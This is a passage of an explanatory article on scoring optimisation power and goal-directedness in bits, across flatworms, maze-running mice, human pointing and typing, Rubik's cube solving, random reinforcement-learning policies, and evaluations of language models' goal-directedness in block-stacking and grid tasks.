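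Chis-Ciure and Levin defend 21 as a minimum. Their figure already accounts for the 100,000 stem cells searching at once, and it leaves out genes whose changes were too small to detect and the ways cells modify proteins after making them. Choosing ten genes from all 138,026 sequences in the study would have given a *K* of about 38, but this would support their case only if a smaller share of combinations worked in that larger space, because otherwise a random search would take no longer. In Hazen and colleagues' fire-brigade example, the share of working messages did not shrink as the messages got longer.

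A later experiment found far fewer genes to choose from. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, measured gene activity separately in 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium, whereas the 2019 samples had each pooled 25 worms, according to the DDBJ, a Japanese archive of genetic data. Only 132 genes differed in activity between the barium worms and untreated ones. Some of these differences may have nothing to do with barium, since 42 of the genes had also changed in worms that had recently regrown from a piece of tail in clean water.

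Choosing ten genes out of 132 instead of 2,700 lowers *K* from about 21 to 8.0, so revising this one input can remove 13 orders of magnitude. Choosing five out of 132 gives 2.0, slightly less than the amoeba's score. The two gene counts are not strictly comparable, because the new experiment used a different threshold for what counts as a change and used whole worms, which may hide changes that occur only in the head.

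Kapsetaki and colleagues also checked whether different worms found different solutions. Ten of the 12 had similar patterns of gene activity and the other two formed a second group, though two worms are too few to establish that a second solution exists. Worms living alone reached nearly the same patterns as worms in groups of 30. Kapsetaki and colleagues suggest that the response may be built into the worm. If so, the worm may not search through combinations, and much of the 37 days may be the time it takes to grow a head. *K* would then reflect how unusual the built-in response is among possible responses, and most of the search would have happened during evolution.

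Measuring a worm's gene activity in this way destroys the worm, so nobody can directly observe one animal's search from its first attempt to its last. Some worms also died in the barium. *K* uses the average effort needed to reach the goal, which has no finite value for an animal that never reaches it, so the 37 days describe only the survivors.

Chis-Ciure and Levin expect some of these objections. They write that "*K* is only as good as the null model", meaning the random searcher, and admit that a poorly chosen null model can inflate the score. They also consider the complaint that every organism obviously beats blind search, and answer that *K* makes the advantage measurable, so others can refute claims about it. The philosopher Carrie Figdor has criticised researchers in this field for ascribing mental functions too freely to very different organisms. Chis-Ciure and Levin reply that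 using *K* requires such researchers to state their assumptions.

That last reply is fair, since anyone can recalculate the table above from the assumptions in the paper. But that doesn't make 21 a measurement of the worm. The experiments themselves establish that flatworms can adapt within weeks to a poison that destroys their heads.

### Mice in a labyrinth

A camera can record each choice a mouse makes in a maze, and the number of options at each junction is known. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected a mouse's cage to a dark labyrinth and left the animal alone for seven hours. The labyrinth has six levels of two-way junctions, with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends in total. One dead end had a port that released a drop of water when a mouse poked it, then no more for 90 seconds.

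All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. Their first trips from the entrance to the water could take hundreds of steps (moves from one junction or dead end to the next), while the shortest route takes six. Wrong turns became about 2.7 times less frequent with every ten rewards, and late in the night about 75 per cent of trips to the water were perfect.

At each of the six junctions on the route, a mouse can take either branch or turn back. A mouse that picks at random has a 1 in 3⁶, or 1 in 729, chance of a perfect trip, so a perfect trip scores 9.5 bits. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as a "10-bit" choice. If imperfect trips score 0 bits, a mouse that makes a perfect trip three times in four averages 7.1 bits per trip.

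Other baselines give lower scores. Mice seldom turn back at a junction, even when only exploring. They go forward roughly 5/6 of the time, compared with 2/3 for a random walker. A walker that shared this habit but chose left or right at random would make a perfect trip once in 191 tries, so the same trip would score 7.6 bits. If turning back did not count as an option, the score would be 6 bits, one for each left-or-right choice.

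We can also calculate *K* for a perfect trip. A random walker that goes back in whenever it steps out of the entrance needs 1,290 steps on average to reach the water. The mouse needs six, so its *K* is 2.3, or 7.7 bits, about the same as the amoeba's *K* for 100 micrometres. But the mouse learned the route in one night, and on an early trip of 300 steps its *K* would have been only 0.6. Comparing a mouse with itself is much safer than comparing it with an amoeba, because the maze and the baseline stay the same.

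Some of the mice's apparent skill might have come from following a scent trail they had left to the water. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by rotating the maze half a turn after four mice had learned the route, so that any scent trail would lead to the opposite dead end. Three of the four went to the correct port on their first entry, and the fourth visited the wrong place once before finding it.

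The mice were also good at getting out. On their first trip into the maze, most of them went straight home from a dead end, making the right choice at six junctions in a row. This scores 3.5 bits rather than 9.5, because a random walker that reaches the exit also finishes with a direct stretch of some length, which sometimes starts at a dead end. In reverse, a direct run from a dead end looks like a random walk into the maze that avoids turning back at six junctions, which has a probability of (2/3)⁶, or about 9 per cent. Most of the 19 mice did it on their first attempt, which is still strong evidence of skill.

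### Learning speed and exploration

Rosenberg and colleagues compare the labyrinth with the two-choice tasks that are common in neuroscience. In one, a mouse turns a steering wheel left or right depending on where a light appears. The mouse needs about 10,000 trials over three to six weeks before it stops improving, and its performance is then only about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that this mouse learns 1 bit from about 5,000 rewards, whereas a mouse in the labyrinth learns about 10 bits from 10 rewards. Learning in the labyrinth is therefore 5,000 times faster per reward, and they estimate that it is 6,000 times faster per unit of time. Their abstract gives a more cautious factor of 1,000.

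The bits for the two tasks are counted differently. The paper defines a task's complexity as the mutual information between situations and correct actions, which can't exceed log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, when there are three actions. The 9.5 bits come from adding log₂ 3 for each of the six junctions, as in Harwood and colleagues' formula for what an optimal policy reveals. By that method, the steering-wheel task, which has two situations with two possible actions each, is worth 2 bits instead of 1. This halves the difference, but it is still very large.

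Counting only rewards also leaves out most of the practice. A mouse makes about 2,000 choices per hour in the labyrinth, nearly all unrewarded. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026), mice in a three-dimensional labyrinth again learned a complex route within a few rewards. Computer models of their behaviour suggested that much of the learning happened before the first reward, while the mice were exploring, and the mouse with the steering wheel has far less to explore.

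In the original labyrinth, the mice spent most of their time exploring, even after they knew the way to the water. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how many visits to dead ends a mouse made before it had seen half of the 64 dead ends. An explorer with a perfect memory needs 32 visits. The mice needed about 83 on average, and a simulated random walker about 139. If search effort is measured in visits, the mice have a *K* of only 0.2, or 0.75 bits.

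No explorer could have a *K* above 0.64 in this task, because the random walker needs only about four times as many visits as a perfect explorer. Chis-Ciure and Levin want to put amoebas, flatworms and vertebrate brains on a single scale. On that scale, the best possible explorer of this maze would rank below an amoeba crawling 100 micrometres, and the flatworm would be about twenty orders of magnitude ahead of both.

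Rosenberg and colleagues also simulated a more demanding baseline, a walker with no memory of the maze but with the same turning habits as the mice, such as going forward and alternating between left and right. It reached about 87 per cent of the mice's efficiency. The mice therefore owe most of their advantage over the random walker to a few habits that require them to remember only their last turn. Compared with the walker that shares these habits, their *K* is 0.06.

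Other researchers measure the distance from perfect performance instead of the distance from chance. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* describes eight mice that learned four mazes in succession, and counts how many steps they took beyond the shortest route. That number fell with experience in every maze. This measure needs no random baseline, but it requires knowing the best solution, which is easy to find for a maze and practically impossible to find for a flatworm exposed to barium.

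Animals can also get the same score for their final route despite differences in how they found it. Zheng and colleagues tested mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, two parts of the brain that many researchers consider essential for rapid learning. These mice also learned the labyrinth and remembered it for weeks. They took longer than normal mice, mainly because they explored less efficiently, but a perfect trip scores the same number of bits for either group.

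## Human performance measured in bits

### Pointing at a target

When someone taps a target with a pen, we can use a ruler to measure the share of space they hit. In *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System in Controlling the Amplitude of Movement* (1954), the psychologist Paul Fitts asked 16 students to tap two metal plates alternately with a stylus, as many times as they could in 15 seconds. He varied the width of the plates from a quarter of an inch to 2 inches and the distance between their centres from 2 to 16 inches. He told the students to put accuracy before speed, and they missed only 1.2 per cent of the time.

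For a distance *D* and a plate of width *W*, Fitts defined an index of difficulty:

$$\log_2 \frac{2D}{W}$$

A line that runs from the starting point to the target and the same distance beyond it is 2*D* long, and the plate covers *W* of it. A stylus that lands on the line at random therefore hits the plate with probability *W*/(2*D*), so the index equals the optimisation power of a hit. A quarter-inch plate 16 inches away covers 1/128 of the line, so hitting it has an optimisation power of 7 bits.

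| Width of plate | Distance | Index of difficulty | Time per tap | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inches | 2 inches | 1 bit | 0.18 seconds | 5.6 bits per second |
| 1 inch | 4 inches | 3 bits | 0.26 seconds | 11.5 bits per second |
| 1/2 inch | 8 inches | 5 bits | 0.47 seconds | 10.7 bits per second |
| 1/4 inch | 16 inches | 7 bits | 0.73 seconds | 9.6 bits per second |

The time per tap rises almost in a straight line with the index. For all 16 combinations of width and distance, the best-fitting line is

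$$T = 0.013 + 0.095 \log_2 \frac{2D}{W} \text{ seconds},$$

which accounts for about 97 per cent of the variation in the average times. Each extra bit takes about a tenth of a second, whether it comes from halving the width or doubling the distance. Four of the combinations have an index of 4 bits, from a quarter-inch plate 2 inches away to a 2-inch plate 16 inches away, and their times are all between 0.36 and 0.39 seconds. This relation is now known as Fitts's law. *Fitts’ Law* gives its general form, with two constants that depend on the pointing device.

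Fitts himself predicted that time would be directly proportional to the index, with no constant added. He divided the index by the time to get a rate in bits per second, which stayed between 10.3 and 11.5 in the eight best conditions. It fell furthest in the easiest condition. (His text says that the plates there were 1 inch wide, but his table of results shows that they were 2 inches wide.)

The prediction works less well in another of his experiments, in which students moved washers from one pin to another. The best-fitting line starts at 0.15 seconds, probably because the index covers the accuracy of the movement but not the time needed to grasp a washer. Each extra bit still took about 0.09 seconds.

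When Fitts replaced the 1-ounce stylus with a 1-pound one, the time per tap in the hardest condition rose only from 0.73 to 0.78 seconds, so muscle strength does not seem to set the limit. He concluded that the nervous system can control only a limited number of bits of movement per second.

The score in bits depends on the baseline. Fitts calls the length of 2*D* arbitrary, because nobody knows the range of movements a person is choosing from. With a line of length *D*, every hit would score 1 bit less, and the rate in the hardest condition would drop from 9.6 to 8.2 bits per second. The index also leaves out direction. If the stylus could land anywhere on a table 32 inches square, hitting a plate 6 inches long and a quarter of an inch wide would score 9.4 bits, and the rate would be 12.9 bits per second.

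The choice of baseline matters less when we compare performances on the same targets. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people achieved 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second with a mouse and 0.3 to 0.5 with a brain–computer interface. A different range for the random taps would change these figures, but the mouse would still score higher.

### Ten bits per second

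In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, published in *Neuron*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) extend this kind of measurement to typing, games and feats of memory. They estimate that human behaviour has an information rate of about 10 bits per second, while the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. They ask why people use so little of what their senses take in.

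One way to measure human performance in bits is to count how many different actions a person could take in a given time, with likely actions counting for less than surprising ones. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry 4.8 bits. But English is so predictable that a character carries only about 1 bit on average, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and 1,000 is about 2¹⁰.

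Differences that do not matter to the task, such as whether a typist holds a key down for 91 or 92 milliseconds, count as noise. Formally, the rate is the mutual information between a person's actions and their context, which includes the task and everything the person has done so far. If the typist makes no mistakes, the mutual information equals the entropy of the keystrokes, because the manuscript determines every one.

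| Activity | What Zheng and Meister count | Rate they report |
|---|---|---|
| Typing English | 10 characters a second at 1 bit each | 10 bits per second |
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 bits per second |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 52! possible orders in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 bits per second |
| Playing Tetris | 36 placements for a piece, 3 to 4 pieces a second | about 7 bits per second |
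| Playing StarCraft | 1,000 actions a minute at 1 bit each | 10 or 16.7 bits per second |
| Recognising objects | usually 2 objects from 1,000 nouns in half a second | 30 to 50 bits per second |

Some of these figures don't follow from the inputs. Choosing one of 36 placements is worth 5.2 bits, so placing 3 to 4 Tetris pieces a second gives 15 to 21 bits per second, not 7. For StarCraft, a fast-paced strategy game, the paper's summary table gives 10 bits per second, but the calculation in its appendix gives 16.7. The paper also gives 20 bits for naming one object out of 1,000. The correct figure is about 10, although naming two objects in half a second does work out to 40 bits per second.

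The corrected rates still mostly lie between 5 and 50 bits per second, so the estimate holds as an order of magnitude. Older experiments on reaction times also fit it. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes the psychologist William Hick's 1952 finding that reaction time rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of choices. People gain information at a constant rate in such tasks, which Zheng and Meister put at about 5 bits per second. Estimates for the same skill can still differ widely. Their figure for speech in 17 languages is 39 bits per second, but applying their typing method to a narrator who speaks 160 words a minute gives only 13. They explain that the higher figure ignores much of the redundancy in language.

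Most of these rates also come from experts at their best. A world record is the best of many attempts, so it is likely to include some luck as well as skill. We would also need the failed attempts to work out an average.

### Choosing actions and reaching outcomes

Zheng and Meister's rate measures how precisely the context determines a person's actions, whether or not the actions achieve anything. Suppose a typist's hands rest one key too far to the right, so that every letter comes out as its neighbour. The manuscript still determines every keystroke, so the mutual information between them is the same as for a perfect copy. But the page is gibberish, and if the typist wanted an accurate copy, the result scores about 0 bits of optimisation power.

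The two measures agree when only one result is acceptable and the baseline matches the way we counted the actions. A typist who exactly copies 600 characters of English in a minute scores about 600 bits, or 10 per second, against a baseline that produces typical English text. Against a baseline of random keys, the same copy scores about 2,850 bits, or 48 per second.

Optimisation power and information rate differ when several results are equally good. In the object-recognition experiment, people saw 16 drawings for half a second and could name any of them. If all 16 objects are among the 1,000 nouns, two different nouns chosen at random would both be right about once in 4,200 tries. Naming two objects correctly therefore scores 12 bits of optimisation power, or 24 bits per second, compared with an information rate of 40 bits per second.

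A small choice can also have a very improbable result, as when Armstrong's idiot king gets a bridge just by ordering one. Someone who acted at 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would make about 32 billion bits of choices. The total would be the same whether the person spent the century governing a country or copying telephone directories.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. But he told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, who is thanked in the paper for his comments, told Scientific American that the paper reveals a speed limit on conscious thought, roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation.

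Matt Angle writes in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that perception and behaviour seem to be limited to less than 50 bits per second across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He writes for Paradromics, a brain implant company, so he has an interest in the answer. Zheng and Meister argue that most patients need only a few bits per second to and from the brain, and that speech can carry this much without surgery.

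Whether the signals for standing and walking belong in the rate depends on which differences in movement should count. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) counts only those that change the result of the task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. By that rule, a person's exact joint angles would mostly not count if they only want to cross a room. But random muscle signals would almost never keep a person upright, so crossing the room would score very many bits of optimisation power against that baseline, even though the walker consciously chooses very little.

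### Solving a Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, and one of them is solved. If the baseline makes all arrangements equally likely and someone wants only the solved one, a solution scores 65 bits. Zheng and Meister describe a champion who studied a cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded, taking 12.78 seconds in total. Dividing 65 bits by 5.5 seconds gives 11.8 bits per second for the time spent looking. Zheng and Meister print the number of arrangements as 4.3 × 10¹⁶, but they use the correct 65 bits in their calculation.

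The champion does need all 65 bits. A solver who never looks at the cube can only make a fixed series of turns, which solves just one of the possible arrangements, so the best blind solver succeeds once in 4.3 × 10¹⁹ tries. The result that limits an agent's score against the best blind agent then implies that anyone who always succeeds must get at least 65 bits of information from looking at the cube.

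A champion, a beginner with a memorised method and a short computer program all score 65 bits for solving the cube, and all need at least 65 bits of information about it. But the beginner can look again after every turn, and so never has to hold all the information at once.

Beginners usually solve the cube one layer at a time. A randomly scrambled cube has a particular layer already solved about once in 26 billion cases, so completing that layer scores 34.6 bits. The second layer adds 14.7 bits and the last adds 15.9, which brings the total to 65. At each stage, beginners recognise a pattern and make the turns that somebody else worked out, without searching through the cube's 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements. A program can follow the same rules.

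The three solvers differ in the time they take. The champion averages 5.1 bits per second over the whole performance, while a beginner who takes five minutes averages 0.2. A program that finishes in a hundredth of a second averages 6,500, although much of that may be due to a fast processor.

The number of turns shows another kind of skill. Twenty turns are enough to solve any arrangement, if a half turn counts as one, but a beginner's method can easily take 100. Finding a 20-turn solution is much harder than following the method, yet the two score almost the same even if the baseline is a random turner's chance of solving the cube within the same number of turns. The random turner gets only about five times as many chances in 100 turns as in 20, so the beginner's solution scores about 59 bits and the short one about 61.

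We also have to test solvers on more than one scramble. Someone who has memorised 20 turns that solve one scramble scores 65 bits on it, the same as the champion. On ten new scrambles, the champion can score about 650 bits, while the memorised turns will almost certainly score nothing.

A cube with four squares along each edge has about 7.4 × 10⁴⁵ arrangements, so solving it scores 152 bits. A person who can solve the ordinary cube can reuse much of the method on this larger one, but a program written only for the ordinary cube can't represent it. The 65-bit score for solving the ordinary cube doesn't reflect this difference, which is why Yudkowsky also considers resources and breadth when he judges intelligence.

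### What people find impressive

A beginner who solves a Rubik's cube by following instructions will impress few people, even though the solution represents 65 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky notes in *Measuring Optimization Power* that people judge a solution by how much effort it would take them, not by how rarely chance would produce it.

We can measure a solution against human performance instead of random arrangements. Suppose nine out of ten adults who follow the instructions solve the cube. Against those adults, a solution scores 0.15 bits. If only one person in a hundred million could match the blindfolded champion, that performance would score 26.6 bits against people in general. The beginner and the champion have the same score against random arrangements, but their scores against these human baselines differ by more than 26 bits. The human baselines also change as people learn.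 The first person to solve a cube had no instructions, but an equally good solution today may only show that someone has read them.

People also tend to credit a program only once, however many problems it solves, as with Deep Blue and its chess games. Suppose a program that solves any scramble of a Rubik's Cube is 1,000 characters long, or 8,000 bits. If we score each solution separately, 1,000 solutions total about 65,000 bits. But a baseline that draws programs at random by their length would produce this program with a probability of at least 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, so the whole record can't score more than 8,000 bits against that baseline. The sum of the separate scores passes this limit at the 123rd cube. The limit would be much lower for someone who already finds the program obvious.

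How obvious something seems also depends on who is judging. Yudkowsky suggests that chess might look pointless to a mind far more intelligent than ours, because a simple program like Deep Blue can play it.

He therefore advises against using human impressiveness as the basic measure. To calculate it, we would first have to specify how people narrow down the possibilities and whether they are judging a single solution or the method that produces it.

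## Artificial agents compared with random policies

For an artificial agent, we can measure the baseline instead of estimating it, because we can run a random policy thousands of times. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) did this in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* for five standard tasks in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good results.

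### Networks with random weights

Each policy was a small neural network, whose weights are the numbers that determine which action the agent takes for each observation. Training normally sets these weights, but Oller and colleagues drew them at random and never adjusted them. They drew 10,000 networks for each of three designs and ran every network 20 times on each task.

In the CartPole task, which Oller and colleagues call trivial, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. More than 3 per cent of the simplest random networks had an average score above 195 out of 200, which counts as solving the task. If we treat all solutions as equally good, a trained agent that solves the task scores at most 5.1 bits against these networks. Someone drawing networks at random would need about 33 draws on average to find a solution, and would find at least one in 100 draws about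 95 per cent of the time.

The other tasks are harder for random networks:

| Task | Aim | Average that counts as solved | Best average of a random network | Optimisation power of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a cart | 195 | 200 | at most 5.1 bits |
| MountainCarContinuous | Drive a weak car out of a valley, with adjustable thrust | 90 | 96.1 | about 10 to 13 bits |
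| MountainCar | The same, with three fixed controls | −110 | −120.2 | at least 11.7 bits |
| Acrobot | Swing up an arm with two joints | −60 | −75.6 | at least 11.7 bits |
| Pendulum | Swing up a pendulum and hold it there | −140 | −635.3 | at least 11.7 bits |

The figure of 11.7 bits depends on the sample size. If none of 10,000 random networks solves a task, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 3,300 would, and one in 3,300 corresponds to 11.7 bits. Oller and colleagues include MountainCar among the tasks that simple networks can solve, but their best random network fell short of the score of −110 required to solve it.

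An agent can score more bits for a poor result on one task than for a perfect result on another. On Pendulum, only one in 1,000 of the simplest networks averaged −916.7 or better, so a trained agent with that average scores 10 bits. This is about twice the score for solving CartPole, although −916.7 is far below the −140 that counts as solving Pendulum.

The baseline also depends on the design of the networks. The results in the table are for networks without bias connections, which add a constant to the input of each unit. With bias connections, no random network solved MountainCarContinuous. If the baseline agent chose each push in CartPole at random, instead of keeping one network for the whole run, it would hardly ever balance the pole for 195 steps, so solving the task would score far more than 5 bits.

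Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, also ran random networks without training them, but they measured how much the choice of network affects the reward. Their policy information capacity is the mutual information between a network's weights, Θ, and the total reward, *R*:

$$I(R;\Theta) = H(R) - H(R \mid \Theta)$$

Suppose half of all runs with random networks succeed. If half of the networks always succeed and the others always fail, the weights determine the result and the capacity is 1 bit. If every network succeeds half of the time by luck, the capacity is 0. A success scores 1 bit of optimisation power in both cases, because optimisation power depends only on how often random networks succeed.

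The two measures can also move in opposite directions. If one network in 1,024 always succeeds and the rest always fail, a success scores 10 bits, but the capacity is only 0.011 bits. Furuta and colleagues used capacity to predict how well reinforcement learning would do on a task, because a high capacity suggests that a learner can easily tell good policies from bad ones. A variant of capacity, based on how close each run came to the best possible reward, predicted the results of trained agents better than the alternatives they tried.

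### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

We can also score an agent's actions instead of its results. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., NeurIPS 2024) presents a way to do this called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. MEG measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions if we assume it pursues a particular goal than if we assume it acts at random.

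For example, a mouse smells cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or right, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The proposed utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

The calculation begins with a set of noisy policies for pursuing the goal. For each expected utility that the mouse could achieve, we take the policy that achieves it but is otherwise as random as possible. This is the policy with the highest entropy, which gives the measure its name. For a single decision, it picks action *d* in situation *s* with probability

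$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta E[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta E[U \mid d',s]}}.$$

The number β shows how reliably the policy picks better actions. At β = 0, it picks all actions equally often. As β grows, it picks the best action more often, and if β is negative, it favours the worst. If the agent makes several decisions in a row, we replace the expected utility in the formula with a value that accounts for the noisy decisions still to come.

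We then choose the β that best predicts what the mouse does. With β = 0.69, the policy moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, just as the mouse does. Finally, we compare this policy's predictions with those of a policy that picks at random:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; E_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log_2 \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \log_2 \frac{1}{m_t}\right)\right],$$

where *m*ₜ is the number of actions available at decision *t*. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is −0.72 under the fitted policy and −1 under the random one, so the mouse has a MEG of 0.28 bits. (The paper gives 0.19 because it uses natural logarithms.)

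A random mouse gets the cheese half of the time, so getting it scores 1 bit of optimisation power and missing it scores 0. The two measures agree about a mouse that always gets the cheese, but disagree completely about one that always avoids it:

| Chance of moving towards the cheese | MEG | Average optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.28 bits | 0.2 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |
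| 0.8 | 0.28 bits | 0.8 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable as one that always gets it, and both are very unlikely to be moving at random. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could make MEG negative whenever an agent does worse than chance, so the mouse that avoids the cheese would score −1 bit.

The measures also differ when something in the environment often blocks the agent. Suppose the mouse always heads for the cheese, but a trapdoor stops it nine times out of ten. Its MEG is still 1 bit, because moving towards the cheese is the only optimal action. A random mouse would now get the cheese once in 20 tries, so a success scores 4.3 bits, but the mouse averages only 0.43 bits because it usually fails.

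### What MEG guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG does not change if we add a constant to all utilities or multiply them by any nonzero number. Multiplying by −1 turns a liking for cheese into a dislike, so MEG gives both the same score. It therefore fails the requirement, from the 2023 impossibility result, that higher expected utility should mean a higher score.

They also prove that MEG is never negative and can't exceed the sum of log₂ *m*ₜ over all decisions. A random policy scores 0, and a policy reaches the maximum if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. In the ten-step walk, an agent that always steps right therefore scores 10 bits, the same as its optimisation power against coin flips. An agent that always takes eight right steps out of ten has a MEG of 2.8 bits and an optimisation power of 4.2 bits.

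An agent also scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. If all its influence on a later event passes through an earlier one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier event as towards the later. For example, an agent can affect next week only by affecting tomorrow. If it is goal-directed towards next week, we can find evidence of this in how it steers tomorrow, without waiting a week.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid called CliffWorld. The agent has to cross from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. It gains 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else.

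One experiment made the goal easier by extending it from one square to as many as four along the top row and right-hand column. The best policy's MEG fell from 54.5 bits with one square to 24.2 with three, because more policies did well, then rose slightly to 27.3 bits with four.

They also measured MEG without specifying the goal in advance, by searching for the utility function that made the agent most predictable. This score stayed between 46 and 51 bits. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the enlarged goal, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its actions better. With a single goal square, the search found 49.5 bits, compared with 54.5 for the official goal. The search uses a neural network that may not find the best utility function, so it guarantees only a lower bound.

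Another experiment mixed random actions into a good policy. When one action in ten was random, MEG for the official goal was only 3.5 bits. This is probably because the fitted policy must have the same expected utility as the agent, and a random step next to a cliff greatly lowers that utility. To match the agent's losses, the fitted policy has to be much more erratic than the agent in most squares. When half of the actions were random, MEG was 0.3 bits.

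These calculations require running different policies in the environment, so recordings of the agent alone are not enough. The score also depends on which variables the goal may refer to. If a goal can refer to the agent's own actions, any fixed behaviour gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Kosoy avoids this problem by subtracting the goal's length from the score.

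### Ability and effort in language models

A mouse with a blocked nose would wander at random and have a MEG of 0, however much it wanted the cheese. Low scores can come from a lack of ability as well as a lack of interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available abilities and resources for a given goal, and calculate it as

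$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

*R*(agent) is the agent's average result, *R*(random) is the average result of random actions, and *R*(able) is what the agent would achieve if it fully used its abilities. An agent that acts at random scores 0, and one that fully uses its abilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model could measure them any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, or 0.8 centimetres for an 8-centimetre block. Averaging 16 measurements would reduce that error to 0.2 centimetres, so measuring repeatedly should help a model build a taller tower.

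To find out what each model was able to do, Everitt and colleagues separately asked it to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers, each time adding errors of this size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers was *R*(able).

Suppose there are four blocks, with heights of 10, 9, 7 and 6 centimetres. Two random blocks make a tower of 16 centimetres on average. Model A measures well enough to average 18.5 centimetres, but it takes too few measurements and averages 17.5. It therefore gains 1.5 of the 2.5 centimetres it could gain over chance, so its goal-directedness is 0.6. Model B measures badly even when that is its only task, so it could average at most 17 centimetres. It reaches that average and scores 1, even though its towers are shorter than Model A's.

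The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build such towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and to do the same without knowing the heights in advance. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks (three, four and five). AI companies have since released much stronger models.

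Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest but still seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something than when it only had to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built poor towers without taking any more.

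Goal-directedness differed from success. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers when that was the whole task, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. They therefore scored lower on goal-directedness than Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were weaker builders but used their skills more fully. The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four tasks.

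Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it built shorter towers than its measuring ability allowed.

A model might also do worse on a larger task because it has more text to keep track of. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so text length did not fully explain the shortfall.

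The method still assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small tasks. If the model also takes too few measurements there, *R*(able) will be too low and its measured goal-directedness too high. Companies may also have trained a model to give short answers or finish quickly, which would compete with the goal of building a tall tower.

### Looking inside the model

When an agent takes a wrong turn, its behaviour alone can't show whether it has stopped pursuing the goal or is mistaken about where the goal is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also examined the activity inside a model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They studied OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The model was shown the whole grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time.

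The researchers compared each step the model took with the best steps available. The model chose a best step less often in grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model did not seem to rely on a habit such as heading for the top right.

In grids where the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, leaving the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Three quarters of its wrong steps were towards the key.

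In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. Both paths get the same score for reaching the goal, so this score would not reveal the attraction to the key. We would have to propose "collect the key" as a separate goal and measure how well it predicts the model's route.

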